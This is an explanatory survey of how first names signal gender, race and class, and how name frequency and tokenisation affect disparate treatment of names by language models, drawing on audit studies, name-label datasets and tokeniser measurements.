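# First names, name frequency and disparate behaviour in language models

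## How a first name signals gender, race and ethnicity

First names vary with sex, ethnicity, religion, class and generation, so a name gives a stranger some evidence about the person who has it. Language models, which learn to predict text from very large collections of it, pick up some of these patterns. Changing only the first name in a question sometimes changes a model's answer. Researchers study these changes because people now bring models their job applications, medical worries and legal troubles, where a first name usually should make no difference. The cause is hard to isolate because a name typical of one ethnic group may also be rare in the text the model learned from, and a model may handle rare words differently whatever they mean.

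*Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) gives a small example using Social IQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. In a typical item, somebody makes a wish and has complete faith in it, and the model must pick the best of three descriptions of that person. The people are generic, so the best answer should be the same whether the person is called Nancy or Nichelle. But the model in the example was more readily misled by a wrong answer containing the word "violent" when the name was Nichelle, and by one containing "quiet" when the name was Nancy.

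A name-substitution test changes only the name in the input and compares the model's outputs. Any difference is a name effect, whatever property of the name produced it. The test is only appropriate when the name should not affect the output. An and Rudinger give a counterexample: Adam Smith was born in 1723 and Bessie Smith in 1894, so a model should give different birth years for them.

First names also differ in how language models represent them. Before a model processes a sentence, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, has a single token for "Nancy", while RoBERTa and GPT-2, both from 2019, split the name into "N" and "ancy". The number of pieces is the name's token count. For each token the model stores an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts until tokens from similar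 contexts have similar lists. A one-token name has its own embedding, while a name split into pieces uses several, most of which it shares with other words.

Name frequency is how often a name occurs in the model's training text, which can differ from how common the name is among people. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, give the example of Cloud, which some people in China use as a personal name. Anyone counting the name in a text has to separate it from the ordinary word. An and Rudinger found that race and gender are correlated with token count and frequency across American names. A difference in how a model treats Nancy and Nichelle could therefore come from any of these properties or from several at once.

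### The résumé experiment

Social scientists used name substitution to study employers long before it was applied to software. The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004), for which the researchers sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They answered most advertisements with four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly assigned a distinctively African-American name to one résumé and a distinctively White name to the other.

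To choose names, Bertrand and Mullainathan first searched the birth certificates of all babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 for names with the highest ratio of frequency in one racial group to frequency in the other. For each name, they then asked 30 people in public places in Chicago whether it sounded White, African-American or something else. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black names in the birth records, because many of the people in Chicago did not hear them that way.

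Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with African-American names. That is about 50 percent more callbacks, roughly the same increase as eight more years of work experience gave. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for White names but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for African-American names, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant.

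Because names were assigned to résumés at random, the gap in callbacks must come from the names, but not necessarily from race alone. Bertrand and Mullainathan wrote that, strictly, their effects concern the "racial soundingness" of names. An employer may overlook the name or not read it as a sign of race, and the experiment does not cover Black applicants with names such as Emily. To test whether employers were reacting to social class, Bertrand and Mullainathan compared each name's callback rate with the education of the mothers who gave that name, and found little relationship.

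A test of a language model uses the same design, with the model in place of the employer. The experimenter can easily repeat a question thousands of times, and the name can't go unread, as it might with a hurried employer, because every token of the prompt enters the computation. The Chicago survey is harder to adapt. Its respondents came from the same society as the employers, so their perception of a name was a fair guide to how employers would perceive it. Researchers can't be as sure that such a survey shows what a model associates with a name.

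### The researcher's label and the model's association

A first name is a demographic proxy when it stands in for an unstated group membership. In a name-substitution test, the researcher and the model use this proxy in different ways.

A researcher labels a name "Black female" if a table shows that most Americans with that name are Black women. The label is not included in the prompt, so the model has only what it learned from its training text, where the words around the name shaped the name's embedding. If the name appeared mostly in crime reports, or mostly in wedding announcements, those contexts can affect what the model predicts after it.

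A model can respond to "Nichelle" without inferring her race. It may react to a famous bearer of the name, a possibility An and Rudinger mention from earlier work, or to the fragments the tokeniser split the name into. It may behave erratically because the name was rare in its training data. Or it may represent the racial group associated with the name and act on that. The output alone does not show which of these happened. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared names with dialect, past conversations and explicit statements of race, and concluded that models respond to linguistic signals more than to stable demographic categories.

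The route makes little difference to the person affected. An applicant who loses an interview because her name is split into three tokens has still lost it, and if most people with such names are Black women, then Black women bear most of the loss. An and Rudinger say that even if tokenisation turned out to be the main cause, the fairness problem would remain, though the finding might point to a technical remedy. The route does matter for choosing a remedy and for predicting whether a given name will produce the effect.

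### Where the labels come from

To link first names to gender, American researchers commonly use the US Social Security Administration's births file, *Baby Names from Social Security Card Applications* (2020). It lists each name with a year of birth, a sex and a count, but not race. The data go back to 1880, but the agency's *Background information for popular names* notes that many people born before 1937 never applied for a card and so do not appear. According to *Beyond the Top 1000 Names*, the agency withholds names with fewer than five occurrences in an area to protect privacy. It also counts different spellings, such as Kaitlin, Kaitlyn and Katelynn, as separate names. This suits work on language models, because their tokenisers also process spellings, but it makes some familiar names look rarer than they would if their spellings were combined.

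Researchers usually label a name with the sex of most of its bearers. *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2021) did this using births from 1990. A majority rule labels Taylor a female name, although parents gave it to 7,258 girls and 6,577 boys that year.

Data on race must come from another source, because the Census Bureau publishes racial shares for surnames but not for first names. *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) uses mortgage applications, on which US lenders must record the applicant's race and ethnicity. Three sets of applications, from 2007 and 2010, yielded 2.66 million first-name records and 91,526 different names. Tzioumis kept names with at least 30 records, as well as names with 15 to 29 records if all of them came from a single group. The second rule admitted Tomislav, with 16 bearers,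 all White, and Takashi, with 17, all in the Asian and Pacific Islander category. The final list has 4,250 names, less than a twentieth of those in the raw data, but first names are so concentrated that, by 1990 census counts, it covers 85.6 percent of the US population.

*Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and last names* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2022) provides a much longer list. The compilers collected roughly one million first names from voter files in six Southern states that ask people for their race when they register. The version published in 2023 has about 136,000 names because it leaves out those with fewer than 25 records. The compilers pooled seven voter files per state, from 2018 to 2021, so someone who stayed on the rolls throughout counts as seven records, and four such people are enough for a name to be included.

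Neither source is a representative sample of Americans. The voter files contain only registered adult citizens of Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina and South Carolina, with far too few Hispanic and Asian people and somewhat too many Black people. Mortgage applicants are people in a position to buy or refinance a home. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* finds that, compared with the census, White and Asian people are over-represented among them and Black and Hispanic people are under-represented. This skew also affects individual names, so for the same first name, the mortgage data tend to give a higher probability that the bearer is White, and a lower probability that the bearer is Black, than the voter files do.

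Tzioumis also tested how well first names indicate race in a separate sample of 20,000 applicants. Names were a good indicator for White applicants, most of whom had names with a White share above 85 percent. Half of the Hispanic applicants had names with a Hispanic share of 65 percent or more. Names were a weak indicator for Black applicants, most of whom had names with a Black share under 20 percent.

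### From a name to a probability

The weak result for Black applicants is partly arithmetic. What a list-maker wants is the probability that somebody belongs to a group, given the name. How common the name is inside the group is a different quantity, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(group | name) = P(name | group) × P(group) ÷ [P(name | group) × P(group) + P(name | others) × P(others)]

Take invented numbers. A group makes up 13 percent of a population. Two in every 1,000 of its members bear a certain name, and so does 1 in every 10,000 other people. Then

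P(group | name) = (0.002 × 0.13) ÷ (0.002 × 0.13 + 0.0001 × 0.87) = 0.00026 ÷ 0.000347 ≈ 0.75.

In a city of one million, that is 260 people with the name inside the group and 87 outside it. The name is twenty times as common within the group as outside it, which makes it highly distinctive by the ratio that Bertrand and Mullainathan used. But a quarter of the people with the name are outside the group, and 99.8 percent of the group's members have a different name.

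The answer also depends on the 13 percent. Black applicants make up only 4.2 percent of the mortgage data. Replacing 0.13 with 0.042, and 0.87 with 0.958, lowers the probability for the same name from 75 to about 47 percent. A researcher who accepts only names with a majority in one group would now discard it. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* describes a correction that multiplies each group's cases by the ratio of that group's total in the census to its total in the mortgage data, then recomputes the shares. With the invented numbers, this returns the probability to exactly 75 percent.

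It does so only because the example assumes that Black mortgage applicants bear the name as often as other Black people. This assumption is doubtful for real names. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) cites work on California birth records in which distinctively Black names were associated with poorer neighbourhoods and less parental education. If so, the people most likely to bear such names are also less likely to apply for a mortgage, and reweighting group totals cannot correct for their underrepresentation among applicants.

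Experimenters have used the names Jamal, Latoya, Leroy and Keisha to signal a Black applicant, but some children with these names do not have Black mothers. In New York State birth records for 1994 to 2012, Gaddis found that 84 percent of children named Latoya had Black mothers, compared with 80 percent for Jamal, 61 percent for Leroy and 56 percent for Keisha. Only 18.9 percent of the Black children in those records had a name that Black mothers gave more often than White mothers did.

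To run a test, researchers must convert these percentages into labels, and their methods differ. Wolfe and Caliskan combined Tzioumis's list with the Social Security file and gave each of 3,757 names the race most common among its bearers, even if that race was not a majority. An and Rudinger used the voter data and kept names that had at least 200 records and more than half of their bearers in one group, which left 5,748 names. Tonneau and colleagues kept only the 50 names most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender in each of three lists. Selecting for strong association reduces mislabelling, but the stricter the selection, the less typical the remaining names are of the group.

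### What else a name carries

Researchers who group names under a label such as "Black male" treat those names as equivalent. Gaddis tested that assumption in a survey. He recruited 7,881 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, and asked them which race or ethnicity they linked with each of 20 names from a pool of 200. He used the New York records to find names that matched in race but differed in class, such as DaQuan and Jabari. About 92 percent of the boys with either name had Black mothers, but 12.8 percent of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 56.8 percent of those who chose Jabari.

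Class affected whether people recognised a name as Black. Respondents identified Black names as Black 91.8 percent of the time when the names came from the quarter with the least-educated mothers, but only 59.5 percent of the time when they came from the quarter with the most-educated mothers. They almost always recognised DaShawn, Tanisha and Jamal as Black names, and recognised Nia and Malia less often. Surnames also mattered. Black first names conveyed the intended race in 75 percent of answers when shown alone, 82.5 percent with a typically Black surname, and 66.5 percent with a typically White one.

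The most recognisable Black names tend to come from less-educated mothers. Among White names the pattern is reversed, though less strongly. Respondents easily recognised Claire and Abigail, for example, which tend to come from better-educated mothers. An experimenter who chooses the most recognisable names for both lists will therefore tend to widen the class difference between them, and may then report the result as an effect of race.

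First names also signal traits other than class. In *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, Elder and Hayes (2023) collected ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names, and ratings of 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 of them. These ratings differed widely even among names of the same race and gender. Johfre (2020) studied 228 American names and found that most gave a strong impression of age, though people's guesses poorly matched the bearers' actual average year of birth. People were also more likely to perceive older-sounding names as White than as Black. A comparison of Barbara with Aaliyah, for example, may therefore compare generations as well as races.

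First names can also signal religion and foreignness. Gautam and colleagues note that naming customs commonly mark religion, but that religious names are used across countries and ethnic groups, which makes them a weaker sign of race. They also describe immigrant parents who must choose between a name that asserts where the family comes from and one that spares the child some stigma. That choice reflects the parents' view of assimilation as much as their ancestry. Survey researchers in the United States now ask respondents to guess a named person's citizenship as well as their race and income, because respondents may react to an Asian name as a foreigner's name.

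The evidence is mixed on how much these additional signals distort results. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* points to three résumé experiments that reached quite different findings on race, although they covered similar questions at about the same time and in many of the same cities. The one that found no discrimination had signalled race through surnames and used generic or White first names. Gaddis acknowledges that the experiments also differed in other ways. By contrast, *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names* (2017) reanalysed an experiment on American legislators, using public records to measure what each name could convey about social status and political resources. It found no sign that these signals affected whether a legislator replied. Together with Bertrand and Mullainathan's check on mothers' education, this suggests that some human audiences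 respond mainly to the race a name signals. Results from legislators and employers are poor evidence about language models, however, because a model may have learned associations with class, age or religion that a busy legislator ignores.

### Identity and perception

Gautam and colleagues hold that nobody should infer an individual's identity from a name, partly because of doubts about validity. Only the people themselves can supply the true answer, so a researcher who has not asked them cannot know the error rate, and an error rate from one population does not transfer to another. They cite a study that compared name-based tools with self-reports from nearly 20,000 people who had published social-science articles. Overall error ranged from 4.6 to 86 percent depending on the tool. The tools for race and ethnicity misclassified people who identified as Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern and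 North African 55 to 75 percent of the time, and people who identified as White, Chinese or Korean less than 10 percent of the time.

Ambiguous names make this worse, whether a researcher labels them or leaves them out. Suppose a tool rates the name Miaoran as 60 percent female. Labelling every Miaoran a woman would misclassify four in ten, always as women. Leaving them all out would change the make-up of the sample. The ethical part of the case is that these errors fall most heavily on people whom the categories already fit badly, including trans and non-binary people, and that sorting people by name can endanger them where a government persecutes an ethnic or religious group.

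Researchers who test models can reply that they are studying how a reader or a model perceives a name, not guessing anyone's identity. The Nichelle in a test question is fictional. Tonneau and colleagues, for example, describe inputs with features that "may be perceived as indicative" of a racial or gender category. An and Rudinger add that a real person with one of the names they use may well identify differently from most people with that name.

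Gautam and colleagues find it acceptable to study what concepts a model associates with a name, and to show that a model connects Marius with the pronoun "he". They consider it "marginally acceptable" to draw conclusions about gender bias from imaginary people whom the researcher assumes to be women, because this harms no one's autonomy but entrenches the folk belief that names reveal gender. They consider it unacceptable to report results about real people based on their names alone.

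The reply works for the test itself but less well for the conclusions people draw from it. A test can establish that a model treats Lakisha worse than Emily. People will report that it treats Black women worse than White women, which follows only if women with names like Lakisha represent Black women in general, most of whom have no such name. The appeal to perception also leaves open whose perception counts. Elder and Hayes recorded how Americans perceive names. Using their ratings to choose names for a model assumes that the model's associations resemble those of American survey respondents, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

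### People the name lists leave out

Nearly all of these studies use only two genders because the Social Security file records people as male or female, from around the time of birth. An and Rudinger acknowledge that they therefore cannot study names that people choose for themselves as adults, or fairness towards non-binary and transgender people. Chosen names follow different customs. In one survey that Gautam and colleagues cite, half of the gender-nonconforming respondents who had changed their name had picked a gender-neutral one, which a majority rule would assign to whichever sex has it more often.

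The racial categories are those of the US census, and the smaller ones are often left out. An and Rudinger found no American Indian or Alaska Native names that met their criteria, so their experiment omits that group. The American scheme fits other countries badly. South Indian names often mark caste, which the American lists don't record. In Germany, Kevin suggests a lower social class. Andrea and Nicola are boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany. Many Chinese names lose whatever gender signal they had when written in the Latin alphabet, as they will be in an English-language test.

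Every source also excludes its rarest names by setting a minimum count: five births in the Social Security file, 25 records in the published voter data, 30 in the mortgage list, and 200 in An and Rudinger's selection. These minimums are sensible ways to protect privacy or keep percentages reliable, but they remove the least common names before any test begins. A group loses more of its names if it has few members in the data or a custom of giving unusual names. The "rare" names in these experiments are therefore rare only compared with names like Michael and Nancy. The tests seldom include names that only a handful of people have, which may hardly appear in a model's training data.

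## Why names of some groups are rarer in training text and split into more tokens

### Counts in four collections of training text

Wolfe and Caliskan counted their 3,757 American first names in the training text of four models from 2018 and 2019: BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5. The developers had not released most of this text, so Wolfe and Caliskan used reconstructions of it. For GPT-2, they used OpenWebText, a recreation of its collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. For BERT, they used English Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a set of about 11,000 free online books by unpublished authors. They used the same two sources for XLNet, though these cover less of its training text. T5 was trained on C4, a filtered copy of a large part of the web.

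The table gives the median count for each group: half of the group's names occur more often than this, and half less often.

| Group | Number of names | OpenWebText | BookCorpus | Wikipedia | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White male | 1,216 | 13,593 | 3,074 | 28,455 | 163,014 |
| Black male | 32 | 12,138 | 2,644 | 21,857 | 125,743 |
| Asian male | 263 | 4,172 | 483 | 10,102 | 66,661 |
| Hispanic male | 243 | 2,215 | 274 | 8,384 | 30,760 |
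| White female | 1,621 | 2,142 | 1,191 | 5,968 | 41,710 |
| Asian female | 156 | 1,458 | 378 | 5,660 | 32,257 |
| Black female | 37 | 1,034 | 578 | 1,566 | 16,843 |
| Hispanic female | 189 | 679 | 219 | 3,372 | 13,149 |

In OpenWebText, the median White male name occurs 6.3 times as often as the median White female name, but only 1.1 times as often as the median Black male name. The other three collections also show a wider gap between White men's and White women's names than between White men's and Black men's. Among Black names in OpenWebText, the median male name occurs almost twelve times as often as the median female name. Men's names are generally more common than women's, but Hispanic men's names are an exception. In C4, they are rarer than the names of White and Asian women, although Wolfe and Caliskan write that every male group there outranks every female group.

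The figures for Black names may be unreliable because they rest on only 32 male and 37 female names. The list comes from mortgage records, which include few Black applicants, and omits names with too few records. Only the most common distinctively Black names could therefore qualify, whereas the White lists include quite unusual names. A fuller list would probably lower the medians for Black names, so the near tie between White and Black men is doubtful.

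### Why the counts differ

Group size matters because a larger group has more people to write about and more people writing. But men and women are about equally numerous, so size doesn't explain the difference between their names. Parents choose from a wider range of names for girls, and Wolfe and Caliskan's list has a third more White female names than White male ones. If equal numbers of men and women shared these names, the average female name would have three-quarters as many bearers as the average male name. That difference is much smaller than the sixfold gap, although medians can behave differently from averages.

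Much of the remaining difference probably comes from who gets written about. The ratio of White male to White female name counts is 2.6 in BookCorpus, 3.9 in C4, 4.8 in Wikipedia and 6.3 in OpenWebText. The same names are counted each time, so the variation must come from the texts. The ratio is lowest in BookCorpus, which includes many novels with invented characters. It is higher in Wikipedia and in OpenWebText, which collects pages shared on Reddit, because both are more often about politicians, athletes and other public figures. Some men's names also have higher counts because they are common surnames. For example, a simple count of "Thomas" includes mentions of Dylan Thomas.

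When a name has several spellings, its count in text is split among them, as it is in the birth records. The Black male names that Tonneau and colleagues took from voter data include Antwain, Antwaun, Antwoine and Antwone, which many listeners would hear as the same name.

Other names have inflated counts because they are also ordinary words. *GRADIEND* (2025), a paper on locating features such as gender inside a model, uses one dataset of 1,398 supposedly unambiguous names and another that includes words that are only sometimes names. The distinction is hard to draw, since the examples of unambiguous names include Eve, which also occurs in "New Year's Eve".

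The problem is much larger in Arabic, where many names are also everyday words and there are no capital letters to tell them apart. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) compiled 58,086 names of people, places, foods and other things from Arab and Western culture, and asked models to pick them out of short texts. Accuracy was highest for items that occur roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times in a large public web collection, and lower both for very rare items and for those that occur more than a million times. Many of these very frequent items are also Arabic words with other meanings. Western names seldom have this problem in Arabic, although Yvonne can be spelled the same way as iPhone.

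Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, correctly extracted Arab women's names 63.4 percent of the time in Arabic texts and 99.9 percent of the time in English translations of the same texts. It correctly extracted Western women's names in Arabic 77.4 percent of the time. A string can therefore be common in training text even if it is rarely used there as a name.

Naous and Xu used a public web collection because the developers of the leading multilingual models do not publish their training text. For most current models, outsiders can only estimate name frequency from public collections like this one.

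### How byte-pair encoding turns frequency into tokens

A tokeniser's vocabulary has a fixed size, so most words cannot have a token of their own. Byte-pair encoding fills the vocabulary by frequency. Philip Gage published it in 1994 as a way to compress data, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split words for machine translation. The procedure starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol. Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary, and the designer chooses the number of merges.

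Suppose that a training text consists of "Emily" ten times, "family" six times, "only" five times, "mind" three times and "Emilee" once. Merges never cross from one word into the next. At the start, the letters l and y stand next to each other 21 times: ten times in "Emily", six in "family" and five in "only". No other pair is as common, so the first merge creates the symbol "ly". Four merges have this effect on the two names:

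| Merge | Occurrences of the pair | Emily | Emilee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | E · m · i · l · y | E · m · i · l · e · e |
| l + y | 21 | E · m · i · ly | E · m · i · l · e · e |
| m + i | 20 | E · mi · ly | E · mi · l · e · e |
| mi + ly | 16 | E · mily | E · mi · l · e · e |
| E + mily | 10 | Emily | E · mi · l · e · e |

"Emily" is now one token, while "Emilee" is five. The vocabulary has 15 entries, counting the 11 original characters and the four merged symbols. The next six merges would turn "family", "only" and "mind" into single tokens, and "Emilee" would still be five.

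"Emily" is more likely to become a single token because the name is common and because it shares letter sequences with "family" and "only". An equally common name made of letter sequences that are rare in ordinary English is less likely to become one. The procedure doesn't use race or gender, but it produces fewer single-token names for any group whose names are rarer in the text or have more spellings.

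The finished tokeniser applies the same merges, in the same order, to new text. It can handle a name that never appeared in the training text because the single characters remain in the vocabulary. GPT-2 uses a variant that starts from bytes, the units computers use to store text. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, but a character of Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, takes three. A Devanagari name therefore needs more merges than a Latin name of the same length to become a single token.

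### WordPiece and the two treatments of "Nancy"

BERT's tokeniser uses WordPiece, a method that Mike Schuster and Kaisuke Nakajima developed in 2012. It also builds upwards from characters, but at each step it chooses the merge that most increases the probability of the training text under a simple statistical model, so the choice also depends on how often the two parts occur elsewhere. In the invented text, n and l occur together five times, in "only", and n and d three times, in "mind". Byte-pair encoding would rank n and l higher because it uses only the count. WordPiece would rank n and d higher because every d in the text follows an n, whereas most of the l's follow other letters. Both methods normally give a very frequent name its own token, but they can differ on names of borderline frequency.

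XLNet and T5 use SentencePiece, a software package that can instead start with a large set of words and fragments and repeatedly remove those that matter least to its model of the text.

BERT has a single token for "Nancy" and GPT-2 needs two. Vocabulary size cannot explain this, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 entries to BERT's 30,000. The two models used different merging rules and different text, and they also treat spaces differently. GPT-2's tokeniser attaches the space before a word to the word itself, so "Nancy" at the very start of a text and "Nancy" in the middle of a sentence are different strings, and one may be a single token when the other is not. A name's token count therefore depends on both the tokeniser and the name's position in the text.

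### Single-token names in the older models

Wolfe and Caliskan found that 61.9 percent of White male names were single tokens in BERT, compared with 56.3 percent of Black male, 30.8 percent of White female and 8.1 percent of Black female names. The rank correlation between a name's frequency and whether it was a single token was .835 for BERT, .792 for XLNet, .772 for GPT-2 and .630 for T5, where 1 means that two orderings agree perfectly.

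These correlations are stronger than they look, because whether a name is a single token is a yes-or-no property, which has too many ties to match a frequency ranking perfectly. If a share p of the names are single tokens, the highest possible correlation is about √(3p(1 − p)). Wolfe and Caliskan's figures imply that about 40 percent of all the names were single tokens in BERT and 19 percent in T5, so the maximums are about .85 and .69. The single-token names in BERT are therefore almost exactly the most frequent names. T5's correlation is lower mostly because fewer names are single tokens in T5, so it is only weak evidence that frequency matters less there.

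Wolfe and Caliskan write that White male names have the highest share of single tokens in every model, but their table shows an exception in GPT-2, where the share is .541 for Black female names and .535 for White male names. The .541 represents 20 of 37 names, and with 19 the share would be lower than for White male names. The figure is surprisingly high and may be an error. Only three of the same 37 names are single tokens in BERT, six in XLNet and one in T5. Black women's names are also less frequent than White women's in OpenWebText, yet GPT-2's single-token share for White women's names is only .211.

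### First names in current tokenisers

These four models are now mainly of historical interest, and later ones have much larger vocabularies. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) ran 497,583 different first names through the tokenisers of twelve models, including GPT-5, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Most of the names came from Florida's voter file of June 2022. Several of the models share a tokeniser, so there are eight distinct tokenisers.

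Only 23,095 names, or 4.6 percent, were a single token in at least one of the twelve, and 4,052 were a single token in all of them. The number of single-token names ranged from 4,998 in DeepSeek-V3.2 to 20,020 in Aya Expanse, a multilingual model from Cohere. These percentages are low partly because the list is long and includes many names that very few people have.

Nayeem and Rafiei also counted generously, treating a name as a single token if any of eight forms of it was one, with or without capitals and with or without a space in front. Only 6,769 of the 13,575 single-token names they counted for GPT-5's tokeniser are single tokens in the form a name usually takes mid-sentence, with an initial capital and a space before it. Some of the others are probably lower-case words that are also names. The mid-sentence figure for DeepSeek-V3.2 is zero, which is more likely due to how the software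 handles the space than to the tokeniser splitting even the most common English names.

Larger vocabularies have not brought a proportional increase in single-token names. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) lists about 100,000 entries for GPT-4's tokeniser and 200,000 for GPT-5's. The number of names that are a single token in mid-sentence form rose by only a third between the two, from 5,051 to 6,769. Qwen3's tokeniser has about 151,000 entries but only eight more of these names than GPT-4's. Developers have presumably used most of the additional entries for other languages and computer code.

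To compare groups, Nayeem and Rafiei kept 7,469 names that had at least 100 records and a share of at least 70 percent in one racial group and one gender. The table shows their results beside Wolfe and Caliskan's for BERT. The percentages are not directly comparable because the name lists differ and because it is easier for a name to be a single token in at least one of twelve tokenisers than in BERT's.

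| Group | Names in 2021 list | One token in BERT | Names in 2026 list | One token in at least one of twelve | One token in all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White male | 1,216 | 61.9% | 1,433 | 64.8% | 14.9% |
| Black male | 32 | 56.3% | 648 | 25.2% | 2.9% |
| Asian male | 263 | 33.1% | 286 | 57.3% | 10.8% |
| Hispanic male | 243 | 32.9% | 637 | 37.5% | 3.6% |
| White female | 1,621 | 30.8% | 2,100 | 35.1% | 5.0% |
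| Asian female | 156 | 21.8% | 289 | 35.6% | 6.9% |
| Black female | 37 | 8.1% | 879 | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Hispanic female | 189 | 12.2% | 1,197 | 16.7% | 2.5% |

White male names still come first and Black female names last, but with 648 Black male names in the list instead of 32, Black and White men are no longer nearly tied. The gap between them is about 40 percentage points, larger than the 30-point gap between White men and White women. This supports the suspicion that Wolfe and Caliskan's few Black male names were unusually common. In An and Rudinger's larger list, taken from voter data, White names were also much more likely than those of any other racial group to be single tokens in BERT's tokeniser.

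Nayeem and Rafiei then adjusted for the names' length and popularity. Shorter names and more common names were more likely to be single tokens, but the differences between groups remained. They estimate that if a White name had a 50 percent chance of being a single token in at least one tokeniser, a Black name of the same gender, length and popularity would have a chance of about 30 percent, a Hispanic name 32 percent and an Asian name 61 percent. If a woman's name had a 50 percent chance, a comparable man's name would have a 77 percent chance.

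This does not show that tokenisers disadvantage some names for reasons beyond name frequency. The adjustment used the number of people with each name in the Florida records, but a tokeniser's merges depend on how often the name occurs in text. If men are written about more than women, a man's name will occur in text more often than a woman's name shared by as many people, and that alone would produce this kind of gender gap. Separating the two explanations would require name counts from the text used to build each tokeniser.

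The figure for Asian names may instead be high because some Vietnamese and Chinese names in the Latin alphabet, such as Long and Song, are also English words, which would have their own tokens even if nobody had the name. In such cases a single token may be no advantage. Naous and Xu found that models did worst on Arab place names that were single tokens, especially when the same token was an ordinary Arabic word, and did better when the tokeniser split the name into several pieces. The problem was greatest in models with the largest Arabic vocabularies, which merge more everyday words into single tokens and so give the word and the place the same starting embedding.

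### Names in other scripts and from other countries

No comparable count appears to exist for first names from outside the United States, or in other scripts, in the tokenisers of 2025 and 2026. Nayeem and Rafiei leave other languages and naming customs to later work. The nearest measurement, in *Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Patil and colleagues, 2026), covers full names and three models from 2024. It uses the names and aliases of 601 people from Wikidata, a public database, in both Devanagari and Latin script. About four-fifths of the people were of non-Indian origin.

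In Devanagari, the average name took 16.5 tokens in Qwen2.5, or about one per character, 10.1 in Llama 3.1 and 9.3 in Gemma 2. The usual Latin spelling took 5.7 in Qwen2.5. Gopal and colleagues also converted the Devanagari names to Latin letters by rule, which gave spellings such as "imdira gamdhi" and "naremdra modi". These averaged between 7.7 and 10.4 tokens, depending on the rules. Merges depend on exact strings, so even a small departure from the familiar spelling can break a name into more tokens. Converting names by rule reduced the token count but did not reliably help the models recognise that two names belonged to the same person. Substituting the familiar Latin spelling did help, so its benefit does not come from a lower token count alone.

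Indian names gained little advantage from being written in an Indian script. When Gopal and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 in Marathi whether two Devanagari names belonged to the same person, it recognised 9.4 percent of the matching pairs for people of Indian origin and 8.3 percent for everyone else. If recognition depended mainly on the amount of Devanagari text about a person, the model should have done clearly better on Indian names.

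The available figures for newer tokenisers are for ordinary text rather than names, but a language that needs many tokens for its common words will probably need many for its names. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) reports that Nepali, which also uses Devanagari, takes 3.76 tokens per word with Llama 3's tokeniser and 2.32 with GPT-4o's. English takes about 1.2 with both. For Odia, another Indian language with its own script, *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) reports 16.78 tokens per word for Llama 3.1 and 6.79 for gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's 2025 open model, which has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens.

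Somide compared translations of the same sentences into 19 African languages. In GPT-5's tokeniser, the median language needed 1.88 times as many tokens per word as English. Amharic, which uses the Ethiopic script, needed 7.4 times as many, and Bambara in the N'Ko script needed 8.9 times as many. Gemma 4's tokeniser did best overall, averaging 2.38 times the English figure, compared with 3.31 for GPT-4's. Somide also included Hausa and Bambara in two scripts each, to separate the effect of script from that of language. A person's name can also be written in more than one script, so its token count may depend as much on the script as on how common the name is.

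## How models represent rare names internally

A language model stores its token embeddings in a table with one row per token. "Nancy" is a single token in BERT, so the model copies one row, while "Latisha" might be split into two tokens, say "Lat" and "isha", so it copies two. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller versions of BERT and GPT-2. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position. From the first layer on, the vector for "Nancy" also reflects the surrounding sentence.

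Rarity could affect a name's embedding, if training adjusted that embedding only a few times. It could also affect how the model's layers process the name, if they have seldom combined those particular pieces. Most rare names have no embedding of their own and are split into pieces that other words also use. Training has therefore adjusted the embeddings of those pieces many times, but their combination is unfamiliar.

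### Rare and common words in the embedding table

*FRAGE* (Gong, He et al., 2018) compared the embeddings of common and rare words in word2vec, an earlier method that gives every word one fixed vector, and in a translation model. It classed the most frequent 20 percent of words as common and the rest as rare. In both systems, more than 90 percent of the nearest neighbours of rare words were also rare, and they were usually unrelated in meaning. The neighbours of "Peking" included "quickest" and "multicellular", while "Beijing" and "China" were far away.

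They suggest that this happens because embeddings start near zero and training moves a word's vector mainly when the word occurs. In their measurements, the vectors of common words moved about twice as far as those of rare words, which stayed near the starting point. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that the two directions in which word vectors varied most were closely related to word frequency in several sets of fixed vectors. Removing a few such directions, along with a component that all the vectors shared, brought the similarities between words closer to human judgements.

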